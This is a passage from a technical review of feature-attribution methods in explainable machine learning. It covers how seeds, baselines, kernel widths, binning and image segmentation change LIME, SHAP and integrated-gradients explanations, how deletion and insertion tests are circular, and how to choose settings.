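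DLIME uses real records, so it avoids the impossible combinations that LIME generates. Researchers still use it as a point of comparison, for example in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). But like k-means backgrounds and ST-SHAP's complete layers, it removes the disagreement between runs without showing that the remaining error is small. A different sample of patients could produce different clusters and therefore a different explanation, and rerunning DLIME on the same records would not reveal this.

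### Why some studies find high agreement and others low

Much of the difference comes from the measure used. In the German Credit runs by Hwang and colleagues, the leading feature changed in under 5% of pairs with random backgrounds. Averaged over four ways of choosing the background, the top-2 set changed in 14% of pairs, the top-3 set in 26% and the top-5 set in 46%. Even two versions of the Jaccard score can give different values. If 19 of 20 runs select the same four features and the other run replaces one of them, the score averaged over pairs is 0.96, but the score for all 20 runs together is 0.6.

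The number of features matters mainly because it determines what share of the possible coalitions a given budget can cover. Evaluating 1,024 coalitions leaves no coalition error for a table with ten features, but a great deal for one with 278. Yet explanations for Give Me Some Credit, which has ten features, were much less stable than those for German Credit, which has 16, probably because the gaps between attributions were smaller. Hwang and colleagues did not measure these gaps for individual applicants, but the leading feature on German Credit and Diabetes stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs, which suggests that it usually led by a clear margin. A number of samples that is more than enough for one applicant can therefore be far too small for another.

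Studies also differ in what they redraw. ST-SHAP's perfect scores come from reruns with the same background, so they don't measure how much a new background would change the result. The rankings by Yuan and colleagues add up attributions over thousands of patients, which smooths out changes that would be noticeable in a single patient's explanation. A lender therefore cannot rely on an agreement score from a published study. It would have to rerun explanations for its own applicants, redraw everything that its software normally draws at random, and measure agreement on as many reasons as it actually gives.

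## Experiments that change one setting at a time

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, were the first to study systematically how much attributions change when a user alters a setting. They tested seven methods on 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each, trained to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels. All four classified every photograph correctly.

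Besides LIME and integrated gradients, Bansal and colleagues tested three methods with settings of their own. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Sliding patch covers one square of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Meaningful perturbation searches for the smallest blurred area that removes the prediction. For each photograph, the team compared the heatmap at a setting's reference value with the heatmaps at other values. The table gives the average SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.

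| Setting changed | Reference | Other values | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: noisy copies | 50 | 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sliding patch: width in pixels | 29 | 5 to 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Sliding patch: width in pixels | 53 | 52 and 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LIME: seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
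| Meaningful perturbation: seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

On the two ordinary classifiers, changing the seed altered LIME's heatmaps more than varying the patch width over a tenfold range altered sliding patch's. LIME's seed and the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad affect only the sampling error, so the heatmaps would converge with more samples. Sliding patch has no random draws, so changing the width changes the quantity it computes. Meaningful perturbation is harder to classify because its search can settle on different answers from different starting points, however long it runs.

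A test with a tennis ball on a black background shows why the patch width matters. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank heatmap, since hiding a small part of the ball hardly affected the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches gave a heatmap that highlighted an area bigger than the ball. No single width suits both images, and a user doesn't know in advance how large the relevant object is.

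### How averages hide changes in single explanations

Bansal and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each heatmap, including its error in locating the main object. For LIME on ResNet-50, this localization error averaged 0.295. Across seeds, the error for a single photograph had a standard deviation of 0.157, more than half the average. If the noise is independent from one photograph to the next, the average over all 1,735 photographs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.004, so reporting just that average would make it seem that the seed hardly matters.

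The same effect complicates the paper's comparison of settings. According to its introduction, some settings cause up to ten times as much variation in accuracy as others, but the ratios for its insertion scores are much larger. In LIME, which divides an image into patches called superpixels, changing the number of superpixels caused 130.5 times as much variation as changing the seed. In meaningful perturbation, changing the number of iterations caused 74 times as much variation as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius caused 16.6 times as much.

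These ratios compare averages over the whole dataset, where most of the seed noise has cancelled out. For a single photograph, changing LIME's seed moved the insertion score by about 0.043. Dividing by the square root of 1,735 gives roughly 0.001 for the average. The number of superpixels moved the average 130.5 times as much, or about 0.14, so it moves a typical photograph's score at least three times as much as the seed does. This is a large effect, but a ratio of 130 would mislead someone who wants to explain one decision.

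Explanations of the robust classifiers were generally steadier, and their accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less on average. LIME's explanations benefited less consistently, perhaps because robust training protects against small pixel changes but not against hiding whole patches. Robust training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 56%. Because it changes the model, it cannot help explain a decision that an ordinary model has already made.

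### Separating a setting from the noise

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the effect of binning ages separately from the noise of random draws. The model was a random forest that predicts whether a person in the Adult dataset earns over $50,000. Patel kept the trained forest fixed but replaced each age in its input with the midpoint of that age's bin. Patel used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 records with exact and with binned ages, and reran each method with new seeds on the exact ages to get a noise floor.

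| Age bins | Median change in SHAP's age attribution | Multiple of SHAP's noise floor | Multiple of LIME's noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, quantile | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 5, quantile | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, quantile | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.10 |

LIME's multiples can fall below 1 because each comparison between exact and binned ages used the same seed, so much of the noise cancelled. Using ten bins does affect LIME, but the effect is too small to detect by comparing two ordinary LIME runs. The typical record kept the same set of top three features in every condition, although with three equal-width bins, age moved at least one place in SHAP's ranking for 80% of records.

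For Kernel SHAP, Patel proved that binning inside the model is equivalent to leaving the model unchanged and binning the ages in both the explained record and the background dataset. The experiment therefore changes the input as well as the reference, and all of the effect is a change of target. The forest's predictions also moved slightly, with up to 5.8% of records changing class. One possible reason SHAP moved more is that its attributions must add up to the new output, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb part of the change. Another is that LIME fits a straight line across several bins, which averages out the steps.

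SHAP's multiples are large partly because its noise floor is so low. Patel says this noise comes from sampling coalitions, so the floor probably leaves out the effect of drawing 40 new background records. That effect could be much larger. If the age attribution had a standard deviation of 0.1 across single background records, two random sets of 40 would typically differ by about 0.015, which is more than every change in the table except the one for three equal-width bins.

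### Baselines for tables and photographs

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of baseline on five tabular datasets, with from 11 features (COMPAS) to 561 (motion sensor readings). They explained a small neural network with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, and a support vector machine with Kernel SHAP. To score a baseline, they replaced a growing share of the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how fast the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell. A faster fall suggests a better ranking.

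No baseline was best in every case. Four generally did well: a constant, a blurred copy of the input, the input with Gaussian noise added, and an average of training records. The other two, uniform noise and the record farthest from the input, often did no better than a random baseline. Uniform noise had done well on photographs in the tests by Sturmfels and colleagues. Haug and colleagues suggest that with tabular data it produces records unlike any in the dataset, and that the farthest record may be an outlier.

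The success of the constant baseline doesn't support using zero in a table of raw values. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous columns first, so if they used zero, their main example of a constant baseline, they were also using the average of each of those columns.

The Kernel SHAP results also mix the baseline's effect with sampling error. On the two datasets with the most features, the method ranked features poorly with every baseline, which Haug and colleagues attribute to sampling too few coalitions. When estimates are that noisy, two baselines can look equally bad even if the exact Shapley values would be better with one than with the other.

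Scores in deletion and insertion tests depend on what replaces the removed features, as in the pixel-removal tests by Sturmfels and colleagues. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in these tests depends heavily on the replacement.

The choice of baseline changed which method ranked first on photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, for 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18 classifier. GIG and SIG are variants of integrated gradients that follow other paths from the baseline to the image.

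| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| GIG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| SIG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred one nearly doubled the score of integrated gradients, a bigger gain than switching to GIG and keeping the zero baseline. GIG scored highest with the mean baseline and lowest with the blurred one. SIG's scores varied least, but its heatmaps may still have varied, since quite different heatmaps can score equally well.

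*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) measures how much attributions change across ten background datasets, using one test sample from each of four time-series datasets. Of the six methods tested, Kernel SHAP's attributions varied most. The paper's own method groups related variables and stretches of time, and its attributions varied little. The paper presents the grouping as the reason. But grouping also reduces the number of features to estimate, so part of the improvement could come from lower coalition sampling error. Four samples are too few to support a general ranking of the methods.

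Sarpong and Commey propose calling this variation a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline, or present an attribution that depends on such a choice as the single correct one.

### The nearest point on the decision boundary

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends a baseline that meets three conditions: the classifier gives both classes a probability of 50%, the baseline lies within the range of the data, and it is as close as possible to the input being explained. The first condition resembles the undecided prediction in FRInGe, and the third picks one of the many inputs that satisfy the first.

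The search algorithm starts from a data point and moves towards a randomly chosen example of whichever class the model currently considers less likely. The steps get smaller as the prediction approaches 50%. Repeating this produces a set of boundary points, and the user picks the nearest one.

Morasso and colleagues tested the algorithm on four synthetic datasets, three with two or three features and one with 2,500 simulated brain images. On each dataset, the points it found agreed with at least one established method for locating the boundary. They then compared integrated gradients from near and distant baselines. In their examples, the near baseline gave only positive attributions, while the distant one gave both positive and negative ones. They regard the mixed signs as corruption, because the line from a distant baseline can cross the boundary more than once and collect gradients from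 unrelated parts of the boundary.

Positive attributions are weak evidence of accuracy, however, because the geometry can guarantee them. In a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, the shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its coefficient. Each feature's share of the total attribution is then

$$\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

which can't be negative and doesn't depend on the applicant. With the earlier risk score $4u + 3d$, credit use would get 64% and debt 36% for every applicant whose nearest boundary point lies within the data, including someone refused despite having very little debt. The shares also depend on the units. Writing debt as a percentage of income instead of a fraction lowers its coefficient from 3 to 0.03 and its share from 36% to less than 0.01%, because "nearest" now means something different.

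The nearest boundary point shows the smallest change that would alter the decision, at a given scaling of the features. That can be useful, but it is different from showing how the applicant's own values contributed. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only integrated gradients, and only on synthetic data. Their results support the search algorithm better than the recommendation as a general rule.

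### Baselines for language models

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients therefore needs a baseline embedding that represents "no word here". *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared four candidates: zeros, the mask token that stands for a hidden word, the padding token that fills unused space, and the average of all embeddings. The comparison used a version of RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action.

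They tested each baseline on four collections of tweets, film reviews and personal stories. One faithfulness score measured how much the output changed after removing the top-ranked words, and another measured the change after keeping only those words. With 300 integration steps, the baselines differed little, though the mask token consistently scored worst. It also had the smallest completeness error, so accurate integration doesn't make a baseline suitable. Varying the number of steps from 50 to 1,000 barely changed the faithfulness scores, but the completeness error kept falling until about 300 steps.

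Aghababaei and colleagues describe the dependence on the baseline as weak, which is true of the average scores. But averages over hundreds of texts can hide changes in a single text, as with LIME's seeds on photographs. Two baselines could score equally well on average and still lead to different words being highlighted in the same sentence.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) nevertheless argues that the mask token is the right baseline for its diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. During training, masked tokens appear at every position, so the model learns to treat the mask as an absence of information. RoBERTa also learned to fill in masked words, but usually with most of the text visible, and it then learned its scoring task from complete texts. This difference may explain why a fully masked text worked less well as a baseline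 for RoBERTa.

Most chatbots use autoregressive models, which predict the next token and have no mask token. According to the same paper, such models have no learned state that represents a missing word, since they were never trained to treat zeros or padding that way. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) combined its own attribution method with integration from a baseline of zeros and reports that this distorted the attributions, because part of the path lies outside anything the model was trained on. It concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models. The comparison used only the zero baseline, so a narrower conclusion would be that zeros are a poor baseline for these models.

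### Kernel width and sampling in LIME

Critics of LIME mention kernel width more than any other setting, but there is little evidence from real data. In Amoukou and Brunel's German Credit test, many coefficients changed sign when the width changed, but the test had no noise floor of the kind Patel used. Rerunning LIME at the original width would show how many signs change even when the settings stay the same.

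*Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (2024) varied the kernel width from 0.1 to 0.7 for models that classify three-dimensional shapes. Wider kernels generally improved the surrogate model's fit. This does not prove that they gave better explanations, because the kernel also sets the weights used to calculate the fit, so the fit is measured differently at each width. A surrogate with a very narrow kernel can also fit poorly because of the ridge penalty.

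The simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* avoids these problems because the researchers knew the true structure and could check the explanations against it. They also varied the number of bins and advise caution with LIME's defaults.

It is hard to change only how LIME draws its perturbed samples. Patel ran LIME on the Adult records without discretization and then with LIME's default bins. The bins raised the surrogate model's median $R^2$, which measures its fit, from 0.545 to 0.623. But switching to bins changes where the samples fall, how LIME measures distance and what each coefficient means, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these changes. For images, Lindl and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing variants that changed only what fills the hidden patches.

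### Dividing an image into regions

LIME explains an image by hiding regions of it, so the image must first be divided into regions. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, using a ResNet-50 classifier. Two of the methods, Quickshift and SLIC, group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which suits photographs better than pages of text. The others use a regular grid, boxes that text-recognition software draws around the text, or both. Consistency in the table is the average Spearman correlation between repeated runs with the same regions.

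| Regions | Consistency | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 4 × 4 background grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 background grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

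The number of regions accounts for much of the effect of segmentation, which Telnoff and colleagues call the main driver of consistency. In the last three rows, the text boxes stay the same and consistency falls as the background grid gets finer. With more regions, each one usually has a smaller effect on the output, so the same sampling noise disturbs the ranking more. The consistency column therefore measures sampling error at each segmentation, not how much the values being estimated change between segmentations. A fairer test of region shape would compare segmentations with equal numbers of regions, or add perturbed samples until each segmentation gives a stable ranking.

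Adding one background region to the text boxes cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. The insertion test starts by hiding every region, so when the text boxes were the only regions, the background probably stayed visible throughout. If so, the two scores aren't directly comparable, and the higher one partly reflects an easier starting point.

The clearest evidence of a changed target comes from identification codes printed on the pages. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on this dataset rely on such codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions, when they should use the document's content. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 images. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC tends to merge a small code with the surrounding background,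 so LIME cannot score the code separately. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because it includes only images where LIME ranked the code first using them.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, reached a similar conclusion about images in general. They started from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image, and tried many combinations of segmentation, mask sampling, smoothing and formulas for calculating attributions. Segmentation and the choice between scoring whole segments and scoring individual pixels significantly affected their quality score, while the formula, which most research concentrates on, had little effect.

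### Which settings moved explanations most

The size of an effect depends heavily on how far the researcher moves the setting. With GoogLeNet, changing the patch width by one pixel gave an average SSIM of 0.92, while the wider range gave 0.62. Dividing age into three equal-width bins changed SHAP's attribution 18 times as much as dividing it into ten. To show that one setting matters more than another, researchers therefore need to vary each over a range of values that users might realistically choose.

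It is safest to compare the effects of different settings within a study that uses one measure throughout. In the image experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the number of superpixels affected the accuracy of LIME's explanations more than the seed did. For the meaningful perturbation method, the number of iterations had the largest effect. For integrated gradients, the baseline had a large effect on explanations of photographs but a small effect on the average scores for RoBERTa, and the number of steps had an even smaller effect on those scores. In tabular LIME, the effect of kernel width on real data remains unclear.

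Across these studies, the largest well-supported effects come from settings that define a feature or its absence: the regions of an image, very coarse bins and the baseline. All three change the target, and changing the regions or bins also changes which features can appear in the explanation, so it may be impossible to calculate a correlation between two lists of attributions.

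## Choosing settings when the right explanation is unknown

For most real models, nobody knows the right explanation of a decision, so users can't choose settings by checking which ones reproduce it. Researchers have therefore built artificial cases in which at least part of the right explanation is known in advance. These cases are useful for exposing faulty settings, but they rarely settle which baseline or value function to use.

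### Tests with a built-in answer

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-Bench, a collection of artificial datasets whose features come from a known probability distribution. A program can therefore compute conditional expectations exactly instead of estimating them. One dataset imitates a real table of 11 measurements on wines. The researchers generated artificial wines with the same correlations between measurements and rated them with a nearest-neighbour model. They then explained a decision tree's predictions with several methods, including SHAP and SHAPR, a version of SHAP that uses the conditional rule for absent features.

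| Test (higher is better) | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the effect of removing each feature alone | 0.534 | 0.528 | 0.368 | −0.007 |
| Correlation with the true Shapley values | 0.825 | 0.945 | 0.745 | 0.004 |
| Retraining without the top-ranked features | 0.780 | 0.549 | 0.738 | 0.698 |

SHAPR came closest to the true Shapley values, but those were calculated with the conditional rule, which SHAPR also uses. It did worse than random weights on the retraining test, which deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model and measures how much the predictions worsen. Liu and colleagues warn that this test can mislead when features are strongly correlated, presumably because the new model can recover much of the lost information from the remaining features. So even with complete knowledge of the data, the choice between the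 two rules depends on which test one trusts.

Known equations allow a stricter comparison. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used Lorenz-63, a set of three equations for a simplified, chaotic flow of heated fluid. They trained a small neural network to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$). From the equations alone, they computed three reference explanations:

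- the sensitivity, which is how fast each output changes with each input
- the sensitivity multiplied by the input's value
- the sensitivity averaged along a line from a baseline, multiplied by the input's change from that baseline

The last of these is integrated gradients applied to the equations instead of the network. Each explanation method agreed well with the reference built to match it, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between the sizes of their scores (leaving out one variant). Against a mismatched reference, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the methods answer different questions and that no single true explanation exists.

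The same reasoning applies to settings within one method. The third reference also requires a baseline, and a different baseline would give a different, equally exact reference. The equations show whether a program computed the attribution correctly for a given baseline, but not which baseline to use.

A less expected result was that, for six of the seven methods, the explanations differed most from their matched references in the stable parts of the system, where the network's forecasts tended to be best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities. Its explanations may then describe the network accurately but still differ from the physics. A user who tuned settings to match the physics could end up changing an accurate explanation to make up for a fault in the network.

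In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) ran another test of this kind on a simulated electric arc furnace, which melts steel. They simulated about 10,000 batches and computed how sensitive the steel's carbon content was to each input, such as the power of the arc. They trained models on data with varying amounts of added noise and compared the explanations with the true sensitivities. Methods based on gradients or local effects generally scored well when the model was accurate and worse as noise degraded it. LIME and SHAP, both at their default settings, scored poorly.

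Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours methods that measure sensitivity, and a small example shows how strongly. For the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ at the point (−2, 1, 2), with every feature averaging zero, SHAP's exact attributions are −2, 1 and 2, and the true sensitivities are all 1. The scoring formula multiplies both lists by the feature values and rescales each to run from 0 to 1. The sensitivities become 0, 0.75 and 1, while the attributions become 1, 0 and 1. The score is 1 minus the mean squared difference, or 0.48. An exact SHAP explanation of a linear model can therefore score lower than random data, for which the paper reports about 0.55, and changing the defaults would not fix that.

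With a transparent model, researchers can read the correct explanation from the model itself, which avoids confusing the model with the process it imitates. Garreau and von Luxburg knew the coefficients of their linear model, so when LIME's coefficients nearly vanished, they could tell that the custom choice of five bins was at fault. For complex models, Sarpong and Commey describe a partial substitute. Researchers plant a shortcut, such as a telltale word that appears only in texts of one class, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. A setting that misses the shortcut is suspect, but one that finds it has passed a test only for that kind of shortcut.

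Success in any of these tests may not carry over to a real decision. Lorenz-63 has only three variables, and XAI-Bench's wine data follow a bell-shaped distribution that real wines may not follow. In other XAI-Bench experiments, LIME's score on the single-feature test fell by as much as 90% as the features became almost perfectly correlated, so a setting that works on independent features may fail on financial data with correlated features. Liu and colleagues also expect a gap between their datasets and real ones.

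### Deletion and insertion scores

Without a known answer, researchers usually test an explanation by changing the input and watching the model. The deletion score replaces features one at a time, starting with the top-ranked one, and adds up the outputs along the way:

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the input with its top $i$ features replaced. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly, so a low score is better. The insertion score, which the FRInGe tests also used, restores features instead and rewards an output that rises quickly.

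Both scores need replacement values, so they have a baseline too. This makes them circular as a way to choose the baseline for an explanation. Consider again the risk score $4u + 3d$ for an applicant with credit use of 0.9 and debt of 1. With a baseline of (0.3, 0.5), integrated gradients ranks credit use first, and with (0.6, 0.1) it ranks debt first. The deletion scores are:

| Explanation's baseline | Top feature | Deletion score with (0.3, 0.5) as replacement | Deletion score with (0.6, 0.1) as replacement |
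|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | Credit use | **6.9** | 8.1 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | Debt | 7.8 | **6.6** |

Each explanation scores best when the deletion test uses that explanation's own baseline. The same happens in any additive model, because the feature with the largest attribution is the one whose replacement with its baseline value lowers the output most, so replacing features in order of attribution makes the output fall fastest. The deletion score can show that an attribution is a poor estimate for its stated baseline, but using the score to choose a baseline still requires choosing one for the test.

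*Back to the Baseline* used more than 15 attribution methods to explain a ResNet-50 image classifier and varied what the tests put in place of the removed pixels. The replacements included noise, single colours, local averages and images that kept only some of the original's frequencies. Under the deletion score, the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look best by choosing a suitable replacement.

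The paper also proves that this happens with linear models. If the test replaces features with zero, the best order is by coefficient times value, which is the order that integrated gradients gives with a zero baseline. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead, the feature's own value drops out and only the coefficients matter, so the paper names the plain gradient as the best method. (The direction of this second result needs correcting. Positive noise raises the output when the coefficient is positive, so the lowest deletion score goes to the gradient's order in reverse. The result holds as stated if the test subtracts the noise.)

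Insertion rankings were more stable for ResNet-50 because the test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and on average 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. This is worrying because a method could score well simply by quickly making the images more like the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting one score from the other as a remedy, but the resulting rankings still depended on the choice of replacement pixels.

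#### A replacement image built from the model

According to the paper, a good replacement should remove information while keeping the image similar to those the model was trained on. Existing replacements did one at the expense of the other. Filling the gap with realistic content doesn't solve the problem either. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the deleted background will paint more snow, so the evidence stays in the picture.

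The paper's own replacement comes from a search for an image that brings the activations just before the classifier's last layer to zero, so that only that layer's fixed biases determine the output. To keep the image natural, the search holds the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. The resulting image removed more information than other replacements similarly close to the training data.

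This choice is better justified than black or grey, but it doesn't remove the circularity. The program may not find the best image, and each model needs its own, which makes scores hard to compare between models. The method also assumes a network with a layer of activations to set to zero, which boosted trees, common for tabular data, don't have. Even when the method works, the image represents absence for the classifier, and a user may want a different comparison, such as with a healthy patient's scan.

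### OptiLIME's required fit

Visani and colleagues tried to choose LIME's kernel width by searching for a value that meets a stated goal. They run LIME without bins, so that each coefficient is a slope. In their toy example, a curve with one feature, widening the kernel improved stability, because a regression estimates a slope more precisely when the data points are more spread out. It also worsened the surrogate model's fit ($R^2$), because a straight line matches a smooth curve closely near one point but usually less well further away.

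OptiLIME asks the user for a required fit $r$ and searches for the kernel width $\nu$ that maximises

$$l(\nu) = \begin{cases} R^2(\nu) & \text{if } R^2(\nu) \leq r \\ 2r - R^2(\nu) & \text{if } R^2(\nu) > r \end{cases}$$

This function peaks where the fit equals the requirement. With $r = 0.9$, fits of 0.85 and 0.95 both score 0.85, so the search penalises a fit above the requirement as much as one equally far below it. If fit always falls as the kernel widens, the peak is at the widest kernel that meets the requirement, which is therefore the most stable one that does. The fit varies randomly between runs, so the program uses Bayesian optimisation, which tries some widths at random and then concentrates on promising ones.

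Visani and colleagues applied it to a boosted tree model of the risk of death, trained on medical records of 14,407 people with 79 features. For two people chosen at random, the search took about two minutes each on a laptop. It picked a narrower kernel for the 49-year-old than for the 65-year-old, probably because the model was less linear around the younger person. The younger person's explanation was also less stable. An extra year of age added 3.56 points to the older person's risk but only 0.79 to the younger person's. Part of that difference could come from the kernels, since the two coefficients average the model over neighbourhoods of different sizes.

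The required fit was 0.9, which the paper calls reasonable but does not derive. The user sets this number, and it can determine the explanation. Suppose a model outputs $x^3 - 3x$ and LIME explains the output at $x = 0$, where the true slope is −3. If the weighted samples follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation $s$, LIME's coefficient approaches $3s^2 - 3$.

| Required fit | Spread $s$ that gives this fit | LIME's coefficient |
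|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.33 | −2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 or 2.33 | −1.3 or +13.3 |

At a required fit of 0.5, two kernels qualify, and their coefficients have opposite signs. The wider kernel is more stable, so choosing for stability would give the wrong sign. The example also shows, as the point-cloud experiments do, that fit need not fall steadily as the kernel widens.

Required fit is still easier to discuss than kernel width. A doctor can have a view on whether an explanation that misses a tenth of the local variation is good enough, but probably has no view on whether the kernel width should be 0.3. This is a reason to ask the doctor, or whoever will rely on the explanation, what fit they require rather than leave that choice to the analyst.

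OptiLIME also treats sampling error and the choice of kernel width as one problem, although they have different remedies. Instability at a given width is sampling error, which can be reduced by adding perturbed samples. Widening the kernel reduces it too, but also changes what the coefficients estimate. If there is enough compute, it is better to choose a width that suits the question and then add samples until the coefficients settle. With many features, this can take too much compute, and OptiLIME's trade-off is necessary only in that case.

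### What a faithfulness test assumes

There are many other tests, and they often disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break each test into three parts:

- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs on which the test runs the model.
- **Assessment:** the response that counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large fall in the output.
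- **Aggregation:** the rule that combines the results into one score, such as an average or a correlation.

They rewrote eight published tests in this form. Some check whether the attributions predict changes in the output, some check whether disturbing the top features changes the output, and the rest check whether the top features are enough to preserve it. In one of their examples, two of these tests rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The model has four yes-or-no features and outputs 20 for the explained input, where all four are set to yes. The most important features are 2 and 3 in one explanation, and 3 and 4 in the other.

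| Features named | Output with only these kept | Output with only these removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | **7** | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | **1** |

A sufficiency test keeps only the named features and counts a higher output as better, so 2 and 3 score best. A comprehensiveness test removes them and counts a lower output as better, so 3 and 4 score best. Both tests used the same model and baseline, and neither had any sampling noise.

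Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because a list of features is ambiguous. "Features 2 and 3" could mean that these features are enough to support the output, or that the output depends on them. A test can only check a definite claim, so someone has to decide which one is meant. Shanklin and colleagues propose basing that decision on what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it and its purpose. They try this approach on US credit notices and find that it supports some choices but leaves others open.

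This account matches the distinction between target and estimate. Two tests that make different comparisons measure different quantities, so running either one for longer won't make their results agree. The account also offers a way around the circularity of deletion scores. If the purpose of an explanation determines the comparison, both the explanation and the test should use that comparison. The test then checks how well the program carried out a comparison that someone chose on other grounds.

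Whether an explanation helps its reader is a separate question, and Liu and colleagues regard trials with people as the only foolproof way to answer it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested whether scores such as deletion predict how useful eight versions of Shapley values are to their readers. The audit collected 3,735 measurements of case reviews from 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers.

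### A procedure for choosing settings

None of these tests can choose every setting, but each is useful for some of them. A user can put them together as follows.

**1. It helps to write down the question and who is asking it.** The question determines the output to explain, the baseline and often the value function. Higgs and colleagues describe a climate network that estimates the global average temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the explanation shows why the estimate is 15.4°C and not 0°C. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, it shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period. With the year 2025 as the baseline, it shows which regions made 2022 slightly cooler than 2025. All three baselines are sensible, and they highlight different parts of the map.

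The right settings depend just as much on who is asking. With a hospital model that predicts the risk of death, for example, a doctor who asks why a patient's risk has risen since yesterday needs yesterday's record as the baseline. Measurements that haven't changed then rightly get zero attribution. A manager who asks why the patient is at higher risk than others on the ward needs those other patients as the background dataset. An auditor who asks whether the model uses postcode needs the interventional rule, not the conditional one, and should try several postcodes as baselines.

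**2. List the reasonable alternatives.** In the manager's question, "others on the ward" could mean this month's patients or last year's, so both go on the list. So does any other choice on which informed people could reasonably disagree, such as whether to explain the probability or the log-odds.

**3. The budget is large enough when increasing it no longer changes the explanation.** For integrated gradients, the test is to double the number of steps. For SHAP and LIME, it is to compare the explanation with one from a run with at least four times the budget, which roughly halves the sampling error. If the reader would notice the difference between the two feature rankings, the budget is too small. When the software draws a background dataset at random, the larger run needs more background records as well as more coalitions. Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar check against a higher-budget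 run before treating a disagreement between two methods as real.

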